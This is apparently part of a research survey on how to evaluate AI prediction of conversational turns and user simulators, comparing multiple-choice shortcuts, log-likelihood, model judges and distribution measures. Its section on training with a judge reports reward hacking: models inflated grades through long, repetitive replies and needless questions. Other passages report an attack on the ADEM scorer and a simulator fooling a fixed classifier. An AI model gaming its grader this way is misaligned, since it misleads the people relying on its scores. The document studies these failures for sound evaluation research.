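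Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that answering correctly without seeing the question isn't always a flaw. They tested 12 newer models, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. They then read 180 reasoning traces from three of the models. In some traces, the models relied on shallow clues. For a question about exothermic reactions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a car engine over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because the engine was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the bottle. But in other traces, the models ruled out false statements or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong.

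A written trace may not show what determined the answer, but the argument is reasonable for science exams. A model that rejects an option because spiders don't eat grass is using knowledge that the exam is meant to test. The argument is much weaker for next-turn prediction, where the model is supposed to use the conversation. From the options "Was anything stolen?" and "Is anyone hurt?", a model can infer that somebody has probably called the emergency services. That inference takes some skill, but a model that answers correctly this way hasn't shown that it can follow the call.

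Random turns protect against this problem. Suppose the reference replies and the distractors come independently from the same distribution of recorded turns, $p(r)$. With the context hidden, the probability of the list, if candidate $i$ is the reference, is

$$p(r_i)\prod_{j \ne i} p(r_j)$$

This is the same for every $i$, so no options-only method can beat $1/K$ on average. A test builder can accidentally remove this protection, for example by using only long turns as references but turns of any length as distractors.

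### One human reply among machine-written ones

The protection also disappears when a person wrote the reference and a language model wrote the distractors. Of the three datasets in *Artifacts or Abduction*, only HellaSwag was built this way, and it had the highest options-only accuracy.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose the answer from the options alone. On items it hadn't trained on, it scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, the subset that Chizhov and colleagues had selected to avoid HellaSwag's faults. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options and guessing gives 10%. These figures show how much information about the answer the options contain, though a model that sees the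 whole item won't necessarily use it.

In dialogue, even a poor detector of machine text could raise scores a lot. Suppose a model recognises 70% of machine-written replies but mistakes 30% of human replies for machine text. If it guesses among the candidates that look human, or among all four if none does, it will be right about 47% of the time without reading the conversation. With rates of 90% and 10%, it will be right about 79% of the time. A model may instead prefer machine text, as may have happened in DialToM, and score below chance.

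One control is to have the same language model rewrite every candidate, including the reference, because rewriting only the distractors can introduce a new clue. When Ovcharov rewrote only the distractors in the legal items, options-only accuracy fell to 16.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so a model could have raised its score by avoiding the option that looked right. Rewriting the reference removes the speaker's own style, so this control suits tests of quality or of what the speaker said, but not tests of whether a user simulator sounds like real users.

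Matching the candidates' lengths is easy and worth doing, especially since chatbots write more than most users, but it probably won't remove most clues. On the legal items, choosing the option with the most words was right 30.1% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% when it saw only the options.

Test builders should also report options-only accuracy, preferably for the strongest models they test. Ovcharov removed the items that Haiku could answer without the question. On the remaining items, Haiku's options-only accuracy was 20.4%, but GPT-5.6's was still 51.5%. Shuffling the options can't fix this, because the clues are in the text of the options.

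The baseline has to allow for position bias as well. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the filtered items, but only because it answered A to 92% of them and A was right 29% of the time. Ovcharov handles this by putting the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If the model ignores the content, its four accuracies must add up to 1, however strongly it prefers one position. GPT-5.6's added up to 2.01, so it was using the content.

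### How the scoring rule changes the choice

Likelihood scoring avoids labels but makes the exact wording matter more. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-3 the beginning "The bar closed because". The ending "it was 3 AM" had a log-likelihood of about −16, compared with about −20 for "it was 3:30AM". Both endings are sensible, but the first is about 55 times as probable. When they instead scored "the bar closed" after each reason, both log-likelihoods were about −12.

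They made the same reversal throughout COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, so that the model always scored the same text and paraphrases couldn't compete for probability. Their GPT-3 results only weakly support their conclusion that this competition is the main reason the summed rule does worse than their context correction. Across the four model sizes, the summed rule's accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points after the reversal, and for the largest model it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Some of the reversed sentences are less natural, which could have hidden a benefit.

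*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition can't change the answer if the total probability of all texts outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two most probable options. Full conversational replies almost never meet this condition. In the break-in example, the four candidates have a combined probability of about 0.055, which leaves about 0.945 for other replies, while the gap between the top two is only 0.046.

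The scoring rule can also reward the style of the right answer. Holtzman and colleagues scored HellaSwag's endings after a neutral phrase instead of the passage, and the largest GPT-3 model still got 43.5% right. They suggest that many wrong endings were on topic but odd even on their own. This may be why the context correction, which subtracts how likely an ending is without the passage, did worse on HellaSwag than scoring per token. If so, the lower score is probably a better measure of how well the model used the passage.

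Scoring a model by the likelihood it gives each option often produces different results from scoring it by the letter it chooses. When Zheng and colleagues removed the option labels and compared per-token likelihoods, accuracy usually fell. Chandak and colleagues measured how well each method's results agreed with whether the model's own written answers to maths problems were correct. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, letter choice scored 0.26 and likelihood 0.07. Likelihood scoring gave the model no chance to work through the problem, which should matter less for a short conversational reply.

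A model's most probable first token may not match the letter it goes on to write, so letter choice can give two different answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared them and, according to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), found that the written answer is less sensitive to reordering when the two disagree. *BenchMarker* (2026) has models write their choice in a fixed format because first-token probabilities are unreliable.

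Some providers don't release token probabilities. Without them, researchers can't use the summed, per-token or context-corrected rules, or the version of letter choice that compares label probabilities. They can still ask the model for a written letter, rotate the options and take a majority vote. They can also estimate letter probabilities by sampling, as Zheng and colleagues did with 100 answers per item from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sampling doesn't work for whole replies. The reference reply in the break-in example has a probability of 0.004, so it would appear 0.4 times on average in 100 samples, and most real replies are longer and much less probable.

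### Conversations in the training data

Collections such as DailyDialog and the Ubuntu chats have been public for years, so many models have probably trained on them. The evidence that leaked test questions affect scores comes from exams. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, cite an estimate that GPT-3 had seen 45% of the test set of RACE, a collection of English reading exams. *BenchMarker* found that models scored higher on leaked questions.

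Next-turn prediction is particularly vulnerable to leaked test data because a recorded conversation includes the correct next turn, and language models train by predicting what comes next in this kind of text. With a leaked exam question, a model usually needs to have seen the answer key too in order to benefit. Using random turns from the same collection as wrong options doesn't help, because the model may remember which turn followed the context. A test that shows the model only the options won't detect the leak either, because it leaves out the context that would prompt the model to recall the turn.

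A better check is to give the model the context and see whether it writes the reference reply nearly word for word. Many replies can fit the same context, so a model that hasn't seen the conversation in training should rarely reproduce a long, specific one. Frequent matches would therefore be strong evidence of a leak.

Some exposure to test items doesn't necessarily raise a model's score. Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each of 406 legal items and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to supply it. The model came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases, but without seeing the question, it answered those items no better than the others. For dialogue, it is safest to use private conversations or ones recorded after the model's training data ends.

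### Answer matching

Answer matching removes the options. The model answers in its own words, and a second model decides whether the answer means the same as the reference. Chandak and colleagues tested it on maths problems where a program could check the answers. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached an agreement score of 0.97, far above the 0.26 for multiple choice. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.98 when it had the reference and 0.72 when it had to judge answers without it. On science and general exam questions, several matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. The method cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote shorter answers when they had no options to discuss.

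For the exam results, Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that two people judged specific enough to have a single right answer, which meant discarding more than half. They state that their results don't apply to questions with several correct answers. The same filter would remove most turns of a conversation.

In dialogue, answer matching would solve the paraphrase problem but not the one-to-many problem. It would count "$3.50" and "three dollars and fifty cents" as the same answer, but it would still give no credit to a good reply that differs in meaning from the recorded one. As in the film example, a model that always gives the most common meaning would also outscore one that varies its replies as people do.

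Chandak and colleagues suggest listing several correct answers where they exist. This would help tests of quality in the same limited way that extra references help ROUGE.

To test fidelity, researchers could instead sample many replies from the model and measure the share that match the reference in meaning. This share estimates the model's probability of expressing that meaning, and averaging its logarithm across contexts rewards a model that varies its replies as people do. The method needs no token probabilities, and paraphrases no longer compete with each other for probability. But each context might need 100 replies and 100 comparisons, and a meaning with a probability of 1% would still be missing from the sample about a third of the time.

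## Tests of likelihood, model judges and distribution comparison on the same task

Many recent studies of next-turn prediction score models without a list of candidate replies. They measure the probability the model assigns to the real reply, have another language model grade a written prediction, or compare large collections of simulated and real turns.

### Why log-likelihood suits the prediction of people

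For a given context, let $p(u)$ be the probability that a person gives reply $u$, and $q(u)$ the probability that the model assigns to it. The model's expected log-likelihood is $\sum_u p(u)\ln q(u)$, summed over the replies people might give. Because $\ln x \le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$, two lines show that no model can beat the true distribution:

$$\sum_u p(u)\ln q(u) - \sum_u p(u)\ln p(u) = \sum_u p(u)\ln\frac{q(u)}{p(u)}$$

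$$\le \sum_u p(u)\left(\frac{q(u)}{p(u)}-1\right) = \sum_u q(u) - \sum_u p(u) \le 0$$

Any model other than $q=p$ scores strictly lower. More generally, *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) defines a score as proper if reporting the true probabilities maximises its expected value, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) lists the log score and the Brier score, which uses squared errors, as strictly proper.

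Overlap scores are not proper scoring rules, because a model does best on them by repeating one reply. Response selection with random distractors is proper but not strictly proper. Under the context-corrected rule, a model with the true probabilities gets the highest possible Recall@1, but so does any model that ranks the candidates in the same order.

Log-likelihood loses the guarantee under one common way of averaging, in which researchers divide each reply's log-likelihood by its own length before averaging over replies. The expected score is then highest when $q(u)$ is proportional to $p(u)$ divided by the length of $u$, which favours short replies. If half of people give a two-token reply and half a ten-token reply, the model that scores best gives the short one a probability of 5/6. Dividing the total log-likelihood of the test set by its total number of tokens avoids this.

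### What log-likelihood leaves out

Log-likelihood has the same two practical limits as perplexity. It requires token probabilities, and its per-token value depends on how a model splits text. The reply "When was this break-in?" had a log-likelihood of −5.52 over five tokens, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 3. If another model gave the reply the same probability but split it into eight tokens, its perplexity would be about 2. Dividing the log-likelihood by the reply's 23 characters instead gives −0.24 for both models.

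Log-likelihood also mixes style with content. A chatbot may correctly predict what a user will ask but still score poorly because it assigns high probability to capital letters and full sentences, and the user types neither. Fine-tuning on real turns can therefore raise the score a lot just by training the model on how people type. Scoring the same replies after mismatched contexts would help separate the two, because a gain from style should appear there as well.

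A good log-likelihood is weak evidence that a model writes good replies. If a model started to produce gibberish half the time and otherwise replied as before, every real reply would keep at least half its former probability, so its log-likelihood would fall by at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. For a 15-token reply, that is less than 0.05 per token.

### Training on a judge's grades or on real replies

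Gandhi and colleagues compared likelihood and a model judge as training goals for next-turn prediction. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on DailyDialog in four ways. Two versions learned from a judge's grades and two from the log-probability of the real reply. In each pair, one version replied immediately and the other wrote out its reasoning first.

The judge was another copy of the same 3-billion-parameter model. It compared each prediction with the real reply and gave two scores from 0 to 1, one for similarity of meaning and one for completeness of information. The model being trained wrote 16 replies to every context, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the 16.

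Likelihood training without reasoning is ordinary fine-tuning on the real replies. With reasoning, the model wrote 16 different trains of thought, and training reinforced those that made the real reply more probable. If $x$ is the context, $y$ the real reply and $z$ the reasoning, the quantity to maximise is the right-hand side of

$$\log p(y \mid x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log p(y \mid x, z)\right]$$

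The right-hand side can be much lower than the left. If two trains of thought are equally likely, and the real reply has a probability of 0.1 after one and 0.001 after the other, its overall probability is 0.0505, which has a logarithm of −2.99. The average of the logarithms of 0.1 and 0.001 is −4.61.

| Training | Mean log-probability of real reply | Perplexity | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
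| None | −3.56 | 35 | 36.5% |
| Fine-tuning on real replies | −1.72 | 5.6 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, with reasoning | −1.24 | 3.5 | 49.75% |
| Judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 81 | No wins |
| Judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | About 27,000 | No wins |

The log-probabilities must be per token, because −1.24 for a whole reply would mean the model had a 29% chance of producing it word for word. The perplexities can be calculated from them.

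While the judge-trained models got worse on both measures, the judge's grades for them kept rising, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. The models raised their grades by writing very long replies, repeating recent turns, asking needless questions and putting several alternative replies in brackets. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these tricks, but new ones appeared.

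The long, repetitive replies and the lack of wins are better evidence that the models exploited the judge's errors than the fall in log-probability is. That fall could have happened even with a perfect judge of meaning, because maximizing an average grade, like maximizing an average overlap score, pushes a model towards one safe reply and away from the others that people give.

The judge was also weak. Gandhi and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5's grades with human ratings of 50 samples and found correlations above 0.5 for meaning and completeness, but only about 0.35 for style. They then chose Qwen as the judge because its grades correlated above 0.5 with Claude's. With two correlations of 0.5, the correlation between Qwen's grades and human ratings could still be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The tricks worked less well on Claude, which was too expensive to use in training.

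The win rates come from two raters and 100 replies per model, so the 2.5-point gap between the two likelihood methods could easily be due to chance. The untrained model's 13-point deficit is harder to attribute to chance. The raters judged quality by choosing the more natural and appropriate reply, so the experiment shows that likelihood training improved both quality and fidelity. But it used one small model and one collection of written dialogues, and it didn't include response selection.

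### An earlier trained judge

Researchers had met the same weakness in ADEM, a neural network that Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, trained on 2,872 human ratings of Twitter replies. ADEM turns the context, the reference reply and the model's reply into vectors $\mathbf{c}$, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf{c}^\top M \hat{\mathbf{r}} + \mathbf{r}^\top N \hat{\mathbf{r}} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

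ADEM learns the matrices $M$ and $N$ from the ratings, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ keep the initial scores between 1 and 5. The first term resembles the formula in the LSTM selector from the Ubuntu tests, and the second compares the reply with the reference. ADEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with human ratings on new contexts, compared with 0.10 for ROUGE and 0.05 for BLEU-2.

Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues found in *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019) that even reversing the word order could distort ADEM's scores. They also devised an attack that made ADEM rate a whole dialogue system favourably. ADEM had learned from ordinary replies, so its correlation with ratings of such replies did not show that it could correctly score replies designed to exploit it.

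### Judges that compare meaning

Judging is easier when the predictions haven't been trained to score well with the judge. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Ebert, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which a program receives only one speaker's turns and has to fill in the other's. They used GPT-4o as the judge because they had large datasets and many variants to compare. It compared each prediction with the real turn and scored it from 1 to 5 on each of meaning, purpose, fit with the conversation, absence of invented details, and whether both versions would lead to the same summary.

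As expected, the grades rose when the model had more information. On DailyDialog, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.85 for similarity of meaning when it was given only the other speaker's earlier turns, 2.34 when it was also given that speaker's next turn, and 2.63 when the lengths of the missing turns were added.

Ebert and colleagues also had 16 people choose between real and predicted turns. On MultiWOZ, a collection of booking conversations, most raters preferred Claude's turn in 14 of 25 cases and the real one in three. Yet in the same setting, GPT-4o gave Claude's turns an average of just 2.59 for similarity of meaning. People can prefer a prediction that is quite different from the real turn, so a win rate near 50%, like the best one in the DailyDialog experiment, is weak evidence that a model's predictions match what speakers said.

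In *OnePred*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict what a chatbot user will ask next. They reject BLEU and ROUGE because the same request can be worded in different ways. They also reject yes-or-no grading because a prediction may get the topic right but the question wrong. Instead, they score each prediction from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (the same intent in equivalent words). Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each give a score, and the final score is the one most of them chose.

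Across three datasets, these grades correlated with those of five human experts at 0.76 to 0.81. The judges in the UPHELD study reached only 0.23 to 0.40 for content. Better judges probably explain some of the difference, but so does the choice of conversations. Chen and colleagues first used language models to remove conversations whose next question was unpredictable, about 80% of those that had passed simpler checks. The high correlations may not hold for ordinary conversation, where the next turn often can't be guessed.

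They also used the three judges to train a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, and this time human experts agreed that it had improved. On one dataset, its score out of 100 rose by 6.4 points with the judges and 6.9 with the experts. Training is less likely to exploit the errors of three strong judges than those of one small one. But the experts used the same scale as the judges, which rates intent and not whether a real user would write that way, so the training could have made the questions less natural without lowering either score.

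Asking a narrower question may make grading easier still. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge only whether a simulated turn criticises the assistant, to check whether simulators complain when real users do.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MPCEval*, score group conversations without references or judges. They argue that several continuations can be equally valid and that judges' grades depend on the prompt and are hard to reproduce. They separately measure who speaks next, what that person says and whether it suits them. One measure is the log-likelihood that another language model assigns to the evaluated model's reply. This rewards predictable replies and isn't a proper score for predicting people. Human conversations don't rank first on every measure, so a model that imitated people perfectly could score lower than a less faithful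 one.

### Judges that assess whether a turn sounds human

Model judges seem less dependable at deciding whether a turn sounds like a real user. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, fine-tuned small models on customer-support chats from a telecommunications company and compared them with GPT-4o mini, prompted to play the customer. They combined several measures because they found no single one reliable. They used METEOR and BERTScore only on single turns, since a realistic simulated conversation may differ completely from the recorded one.

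GPT-4o mini was also the judge. The table gives results for whole conversations. The classifier tries to tell simulated conversations from real ones, so lower accuracy is better for the simulator. The Elo rating comes from 333 human comparisons, and a higher rating means more realistic conversations.

| Source | Judge: coherence | Judge: fidelity to the real conversation | Classifier accuracy | Human realism rating |
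|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 4.52 | – | – | 1111 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, fine-tuned | 4.82 | 3.81 | 97.7% | 1103 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 4.77 | 3.73 | 99.8% | 992 |
| Gemma 270M, fine-tuned | 4.43 | 3.12 | 98.6% | 947 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 4.98 | 3.62 | 100% | 845 |

The judge rated its own conversations more coherent than real ones, while people found them the least realistic. Veyret and colleagues suspect that the judge favours its own writing. Asking about coherence rather than realism also matters, because people rated GPT-4o mini's customers as more coherent than Llama's or Gemma's. Giving the judge the real conversation for comparison seems to reduce the problem, because it then ranked Qwen first, as people did.

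Explicit criteria may also help. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 Mini graded messages for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave information. Real user messages averaged 4.07 out of 5, while GPT-5's predictions of the same messages averaged 2.94. But a simulator could score well by writing short, casual messages with the wrong content.

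Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, tested the effects of training a simulator to sound natural. They counted a conversation as natural if at least one of three detectors rated it more likely to be real than simulated. Without any reward for naturalness, 42.0% of conversations passed. The share fell to 14.0% when the reward was a judge's grades, and to 24.5% when the reward came from a judge choosing between real and simulated conversations.

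Training against a small classifier that had been trained once to recognise real users did even worse, at 11.3%, because the simulator settled on a narrow range of lengths that fooled the classifier. Retraining the classifier every 25 steps raised the pass rate to 71.8%. So training against any fixed scorer causes the problem, whether or not the scorer is a language model. Two of the three detectors resemble the classifier used in training, which gives the winning method an advantage, but the third, a commercial detector called Pangram, ranked the five versions in the same order.

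### Scoring several predictions together

Another way to handle the one-to-many problem is to let the model make several predictions. *Sim4IA-Bench* has the model make ten predictions of a user's next query to an academic search engine. It treats the choice of measures as an open question and uses several, including the average embedding similarity between the ten predictions and the real query, and the share of search results that the predicted and real queries have in common.

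When scores are averaged over ten predictions, a simulator can still score well by repeating its safest guess ten times. A rule-based simulator that stayed close to the original queries did very well on both measures. The benchmark therefore adds a Rank-Diversity Score. Each prediction whose similarity to the real query is at least 0.7 adds 1 divided by its rank to a total, which is then multiplied by $1-R$, where $R$ is the average share of words that pairs of predictions have in common.

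This only partly fixes the problem. A model that makes ten good predictions sharing half their words scores $2.93 \times 0.5 \approx 1.46$, while a model that puts one good prediction first and follows it with nine completely different ideas scores at most 1.

Scoring the best of several predictions, as Chen and colleagues do with three, rewards variety more directly. In the film example, with one guess, a model that always declines scores 0.60 and a model that varies its answer as people do scores 0.52. With the best of three guesses, the model that always declines still scores 0.60, while the varied model scores 0.88.

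In Chen and colleagues' tests, though, going from one prediction to three raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score only from 49.2 to 50.7. They conclude that three predictions cover the main things a user might ask. That seems doubtful, since even the best of the three was at most slightly related to the real question 37% of the time. The score may have risen so little because the three predictions were too similar.

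### Comparing many simulated turns with many real ones

A simulator can write plausible turns and still misrepresent users as a group. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and too alike, so the AI agents under test succeeded more often with them than with people. Comparing each simulated turn with one real turn can miss this kind of fault, because a mismatch may only mean the person could have said something else.

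The classifier in the customer study compares whole sets of turns. If $p$ is the distribution of real turns and $q$ that of simulated ones, the best possible classifier on an equal mixture has an accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_u |p(u)-q(u)|$$

This is 50% if the distributions are identical and 100% if they don't overlap. The test is a form of response selection in which the simulator supplies the distractors and succeeds when the chooser fails. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses a judge as the chooser. The judge sees the user's earlier behavior and rates two replies to identify the real one.

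A classifier may detect differences that don't matter. Its accuracy on Qwen's conversations was 97.7%, although people could hardly tell them from real ones. A simulator can also be hard to detect without predicting well. On single turns, the classifier was only 63.6% accurate against Gemma, its lowest accuracy for any simulator, but Gemma also had the lowest METEOR score and fidelity grade.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compare behaviour instead of wording. They took 5,000 real chatbot conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. Each of 24 simulators received a summary of the user's goal and held its own version of the conversation. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests and reacted to answers. An embedding model turned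 the descriptions into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorted these into 500 groups.

Let $p_c$ and $q_c$ be the shares of real and simulated conversations in group $c$. Two of the measures are the KL divergences

$$\sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The first is large when the simulator rarely does things that real users often do, and the second is large when the simulator often does things that real users rarely do. If half of real users are terse but only 10% of simulated users are, the first is 0.51 and the second is 0.37. The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines both by comparing each distribution with the average of the two.

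On coding, this divergence was 0.246 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best simulator, compared with a baseline of 0.028 between two sets of real users with similar goals. On writing, it was 0.466 for Gemini, compared with a baseline of 0.020. The baselines are about what random variation would produce with this many groups and conversations, so the simulators' divergences are far too large to be noise. In coding conversations, Gemini produced too few terse, businesslike messages and too many thanks and greetings.

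Fifteen people tested the grouping by picking the odd one out of three descriptions, two of which came from the same group. They were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The ranking of simulators also stayed nearly the same with other clustering methods. These checks support the grouping, but they don't test whether people find simulators with lower divergence more realistic.

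Comparing distributions this way also discards the link between a turn and its context. Suppose people are terse when they ask about code and chatty when they ask for a poem, and a simulator does the reverse. Over a mixed collection, its distribution of behaviour could match real users' perfectly, but log-likelihood or response selection would reveal the mistake. Gul and colleagues similarly object that a simulator could match real users on average for both naturalness and staying on task, yet achieve only one in any conversation, which would make every conversation unusable.

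### The methods side by side

| Method | What it needs | What it measures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, BLEU | One or more reference replies | Shared wording | Low scores for paraphrases and other good replies; rewards common words |
| Embedding similarity | Reference replies and an embedding model | Closeness in meaning or topic | Low scores for good replies with a different meaning; can confuse opposites |
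| Response selection | The real reply, distractors and a rule for reading the model's choice | Whether the model ranks the real reply first | Acceptable distractors; clues in the options; no test of the model's own writing |
| Log-likelihood | The real reply and token probabilities | How well the model's probabilities match what people say | Mixes style with content; depends on tokenisation when averaged per token; weak evidence of quality |
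| Model judge with the real reply | A capable judge and a clear scale | Same meaning or intent | Penalises other good replies; models can learn to exploit it |
| Model judge without the real reply | A capable judge and the context | Plausibility or quality | May favour chatbot-like writing, including its own |
| Real-or-simulated classifier | Many real and simulated turns for training | Whether simulated turns are detectably different | May rely on trivial clues; simulators learn to fool a fixed classifier |
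| Distribution comparison | Many conversations and a way to group behaviour | Whether the mix of behaviour matches real users | Can miss behaviour that is common overall but wrong for its context |
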